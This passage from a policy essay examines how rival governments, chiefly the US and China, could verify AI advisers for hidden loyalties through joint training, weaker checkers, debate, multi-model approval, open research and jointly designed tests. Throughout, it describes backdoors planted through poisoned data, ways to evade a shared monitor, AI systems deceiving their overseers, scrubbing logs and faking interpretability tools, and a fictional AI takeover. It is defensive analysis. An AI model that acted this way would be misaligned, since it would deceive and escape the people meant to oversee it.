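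A government also has to convince people who cannot examine a model themselves. Shulman points out that most voters could do nothing with the source code and hundreds of gigabytes of weights. He therefore wants each political faction to have people it trusts helping to create, train or audit the systems. For example, a treaty that needed approval from the US Senate might have a better chance if experts chosen by both parties had tested the American AI adviser.

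### A system trained together

The two countries could also train one model jointly. They would agree on the data and code, generate the random numbers together and watch the whole run. Each would then keep a copy of the weights on its own machines so that its questions stayed private. They would compare the copies' digital fingerprints to confirm that the weights were identical.

As Shulman warned, a careful saboteur might leave nothing suspicious even in complete records. Joint training also gives both governments a chance to plant something. Each could veto the other's data sources, which would remove obvious propaganda and suspicious code repositories. But if 250 malicious documents can be enough to create a backdoor, that many could get past the veto in a source both sides accept.

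A country that leads in AI would also have to reveal some of its methods. The two sides could limit what it reveals by building a system much less capable than their best models. Such a system might be good enough to compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, but a system that advises on the most advanced AI would need to understand that AI.

The two sides would also have to control later changes. Shulman warns that making an AI system refuse illegal orders offers little protection if someone can illegally reprogram it. The machines could be built to accept new weights only when both governments had signed the weights' fingerprint. Either government could then stop the other from tampering with the approved version, but it could also block a needed repair.

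A government that holds the weights of a joint monitor can also practise evading it. The government could disguise a forbidden training run in thousands of ways, test each version on its own copy of the monitor, and use one that raised no alarm. Each side would therefore want a second monitor that the other had never seen.

### A weaker checker for a stronger system

A country that trails in AI might still get reliable answers from the leader's system without trusting it. Shulman reasons that an argument can be easier to check than to find. For example, most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. If somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute, even if they distrust that person.

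A Chinese ministry could use a weaker Chinese model to cross-examine a stronger American one. If the American model claimed that a treaty limit was safe for China, it would have to give its sources, show each step and answer follow-up questions consistently. If a claim needed an experiment, the model would have to state its prediction in advance and let cameras record the work. Shulman hopes researchers can find rules under which a strong model can convince a weaker judge of true claims but not false ones. They could test the rules by rewarding a strong model for deceiving the judge and measuring how often it succeeds.

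Early experiments give this idea some support. Shulman mentions one by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to insert backdoors into its answers to programming problems. The researchers used the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted checker, along with a small amount of careful human review. Shulman calls the result incremental progress, since the procedures did not work perfectly.

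In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two strong models argue for two different answers to questions about a text the judge had not read. A weaker model chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time after a debate, against 48 per cent without one, which is no better than guessing. Human judges improved from 60 to 88 per cent. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that weaker judges did better when two models argued than when they heard a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

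A government that consults only one foreign AI adviser hears only one side of the case. It would do better to have a second strong system, ideally from a country with different interests, argue the opposite side. These experiments also used questions with known answers, but diplomats often have to judge claims that nobody can settle yet.

Cross-examination can fail even if every statement is true. An adviser could describe a treaty's real benefits and leave out the clause that harms its listener. Shulman compares this with journalism that misleads by choosing which facts to report. He suggests testing readers on questions with known answers. If their answers get worse after they read a text, the text has misled them. A ministry could test an adviser this way on past negotiations, though an adviser that passed could still leave out important facts in a future one.

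The method also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability widens. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a company that mostly uses an old model to monitor a far more capable one. The newer model builds a tool that supposedly reads its own thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. This resembles Thompson's rigged compiler, and a government can guard against it by refusing any checking tool the suspect system helped build.

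### Requiring rival systems to agree

A government could also require two systems from rival suppliers to approve an action before anyone carries it out. If each system misses 5 per cent of faulty actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of faulty actions.

| Arrangement | Faulty actions approved | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 5% | 5% |
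| Two systems, both must approve | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three systems, two must approve | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three systems, all must approve | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Shulman's suggested majority vote among three systems gives low rates of both kinds of mistake. But the third system decides whenever the American and Chinese ones disagree, so both governments would worry about who controlled it.

Independence is also hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written separately for the same task. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.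 The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose each system misses 5 per cent of faults. Both miss the same 4 per cent because they were trained on the same text, and the rest of their mistakes are separate. Together they miss slightly more than 4 per cent, about 16 times the 0.25 per cent that two independent systems would miss.

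Some systems are even more closely related. Anysphere's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, so a buyer who compared the two would largely be asking the same model twice. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. A buyer who wants a second opinion therefore needs to know where each model came from.

Models from different companies may be less likely to share a hidden loyalty than to share ordinary mistakes. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026) that one person or state is unlikely to compromise every leading company at once. If one company's model has a hidden loyalty, its competitors' models probably do not share it and can check its work. He suggests having Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT work on the same problem and flag discrepancies. Models may be more likely to share goals that arise by accident, because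 every developer faces the same difficulty in controlling what a model learns.

Banerjee says this would fail if one actor got into all the companies, or if one company moved so far ahead that no competitor could check its model. He thinks the second is more likely than not. A Chinese ministry would also object that all three companies in his example answer to American law. For two rival states, the systems should come from both countries.

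If an American and a Chinese system both had to approve an action, each government would have a veto and would need to trust only its own system to protect it. This would suit joint actions, such as releasing shared data, but a treaty monitor needs a different rule. If both systems had to agree before raising an alarm, each could hide all of its own country's violations. Either system should therefore be able to raise an alarm on its own, and people from both countries should then investigate. If each system were wrong 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.25 per cent of violations, but nearly one innocent case in ten would cause a false alarm.

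Those investigators might also have trouble deciding which system to believe. In a fictional case in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government orders two rival companies' models to test each other. One model, which is secretly working against its developer, has already removed the worst evidence from its logs and points out everything suspicious the other has done. After a week and hundreds of tests, the human experts find the results ambiguous. Logs would be better evidence if the investigators kept them on machines neither model could alter.

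### Opening the research to everyone

Developers need secrecy to plant a hidden loyalty, so the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to do nearly all their advanced AI research in public. This is part of Plan A, which the group recommends in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, describes the basic agreement. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The countries would then raise a common limit on AI capability, while AI systems from other companies and countries watched each model's actions and reported anything suspicious to people.

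The plan compares several degrees of openness and estimates how much of the progress in AI methods would leak under each. A secret project outside the agreement could use whatever leaked.

| Option | What people could see | Estimated share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | The public sees nearly all code, algorithms and experiments | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors work inside a secure site; the public sees reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
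| Sealed research | Researchers and auditors stay on the site and send almost nothing out | 14% |

The AI Futures Project calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the estimates are right, filtering would cut leaks by 20 percentage points. The group still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under the filtered option, the public would have to rely on a small number of auditors. American auditors might share a company's political bias, and Chinese ones might be too busy to notice it. Under total transparency, anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on partly trained models.

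The group is too optimistic in claiming that total transparency would practically eliminate hidden loyalties unless the two governments colluded. The plan keeps the weights, some of the training data and some of the settings in a database that no human may read directly, and a developer could put malicious documents there. People could ask an AI system to search the database, but then they would have to trust that system. They might also fail to recognise a malicious document in the public part. A developer that could not keep bad results private might choose not to test its models for hidden loyalties.

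To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out of the research sites, the plan would also limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish all of it. A one-terabyte model could still leave in about 12 days at that speed, but because the traffic would be public, a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research. If the disguised data made up 1 per cent of the traffic, the theft would take about three years.

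Politics may be a greater obstacle than engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that rivals who fear the same danger may still disagree about who should hold the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman also cites the plan's own estimates of a 3 to 15 per cent chance that it happens and a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

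Supporters describe Plan A's checks as "trustless", meaning they should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects that both sides would still have to trust the declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. For example, someone would have to decide whether an unexplained surge in computing was an accounting error or a secret project. He also doubts that governments could bring 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power under inspection in about three years, when work on some of the necessary technology has not started.

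Friedman recommends starting with narrow promises, limited inspections of civilian sites and concessions that either side can reverse. This is more realistic for two governments that have not yet agreed on how to handle an AI incident. But it would do much less to expose a hidden loyalty, because a developer would open only the sites and records that its government had agreed to show.

### Tests that both sides help to design

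Joint testing would require less disclosure than public research. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that governments don't have to rebuild trust before they can cooperate, and points out that Cold War arms control began before the rivals trusted each other. She wants verification of AI to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

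In her account, each government has reason to dismiss the other's assurances. Beijing thinks an evaluation system developed around closed American models serves the companies that make them. Washington is little reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong accuses American institutions of using safety terms to protect favoured firms. A similar complaint applies to China's registration rule for public chatbots.

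Dong proposes that third parties run tests that others can repeat, and that systems keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Some code written by a model can also come with a mathematical proof that it behaves as claimed. A ministry using a foreign programming assistant could then check the code without trusting the model. But the proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, so a program could meet its specification and still send data to an address that isn't in the specification.

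The tests Dong lists would check whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate, but they would not directly check whom it serves. She acknowledges that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a single certificate would not be enough. If a developer updated its model every month and inspectors tested it once a year, 11 of the 12 versions would go untested.

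For a joint test of loyalty, each side would fear that the other might cheat. The developer could train its model to pass a known test, and the testers could change a test after seeing the results. The two governments could prevent both with a fixed order of events:

1. The United States, China and a third country each write a set of tests in secret and publish its fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the finished model.
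3. The tests run on a sealed machine that both governments have inspected.
4. Each country shows its tests to the other two, which check them against the fingerprints and repeat a sample.

After the fourth step, the developer's government would know the tests and could help the developer prepare its next model for them, so the three countries would need new tests for each model. The two rivals would also need to choose the third country carefully. Switzerland's neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers, so both governments would want to know who funded and employed the third country's testers.

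Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that the two countries should begin with open-weight models, which researchers anywhere can examine without access to a rival's data centre. They propose a technical working group that would meet regularly, share concerns and perhaps develop common standards for high-risk models. Both governments want a successful open-weight industry, and a serious accident could turn the public against it in both countries.

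Each side could run the same tests on the same file, so any disagreement would have to come from the methods or scoring, not the model. But a programme limited to open weights would mostly examine Chinese models, because the leading American developers keep their best ones closed. Loke and Casper warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. China would have good reason to suspect this if the programme inspected its companies' best products but not America's.

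The two governments also need institutions that can work together. A test result would be of little use if nobody in Beijing or Washington had the authority to act on it. China has many ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it.

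China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the glossary that came out of the unofficial talks gives American and Chinese definitions side by side without trying to merge them. Joint testers could treat "loyalty" the same way. They would at least find out whether an American and a Chinese expert would count the same behaviour as a violation.

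### A system loyal to neither side

Even a system that both governments had helped design and had certified might serve neither of them. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* imagines this. By 2029 in the story, the United States and China have built enormous arsenals under the direction of AI systems more intelligent than any human. Each government believes its own system is loyal, but both systems secretly have their own goals.

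The two AI systems propose a peace agreement under which both countries will replace them with a new system, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposedly for both nations to flourish. The American and Chinese systems design it together. International monitors watch the United States remove the old system from its chips, and China does the same. But Consensus-1's actual goals are a compromise between those of the two systems that designed it. It waits until people trust it completely, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

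The story depends on both systems being far more capable than the people checking them, having harmful goals, and cooperating without being caught. These assumptions may prove false, and a thought experiment gives no evidence of how likely they are. But the story does show a weakness in joint certification. Each government checks the system for signs that its rival has rigged it, so both may miss a fault with another source.

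A less dramatic version could happen with existing technology. If an outsider poisoned a public source of code, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils, both governments might approve the code for training a joint model because neither would link it to its rival. They would so need to test the model for loyalty to third parties, including criminals and the companies that helped to build it, and for harmful goals that serve nobody.

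They could also avoid the worst mistakes in the story, where the governments let the old systems design their own replacement and relied on advice from the same systems when they approved it. Under a real agreement, people could design the new system and check it with older or simpler tools that the suspect systems had never been able to change. Consensus-1 also has no rival once both countries have installed it. If the United States and China each kept a separate national system running, they could still compare the joint system with their own.
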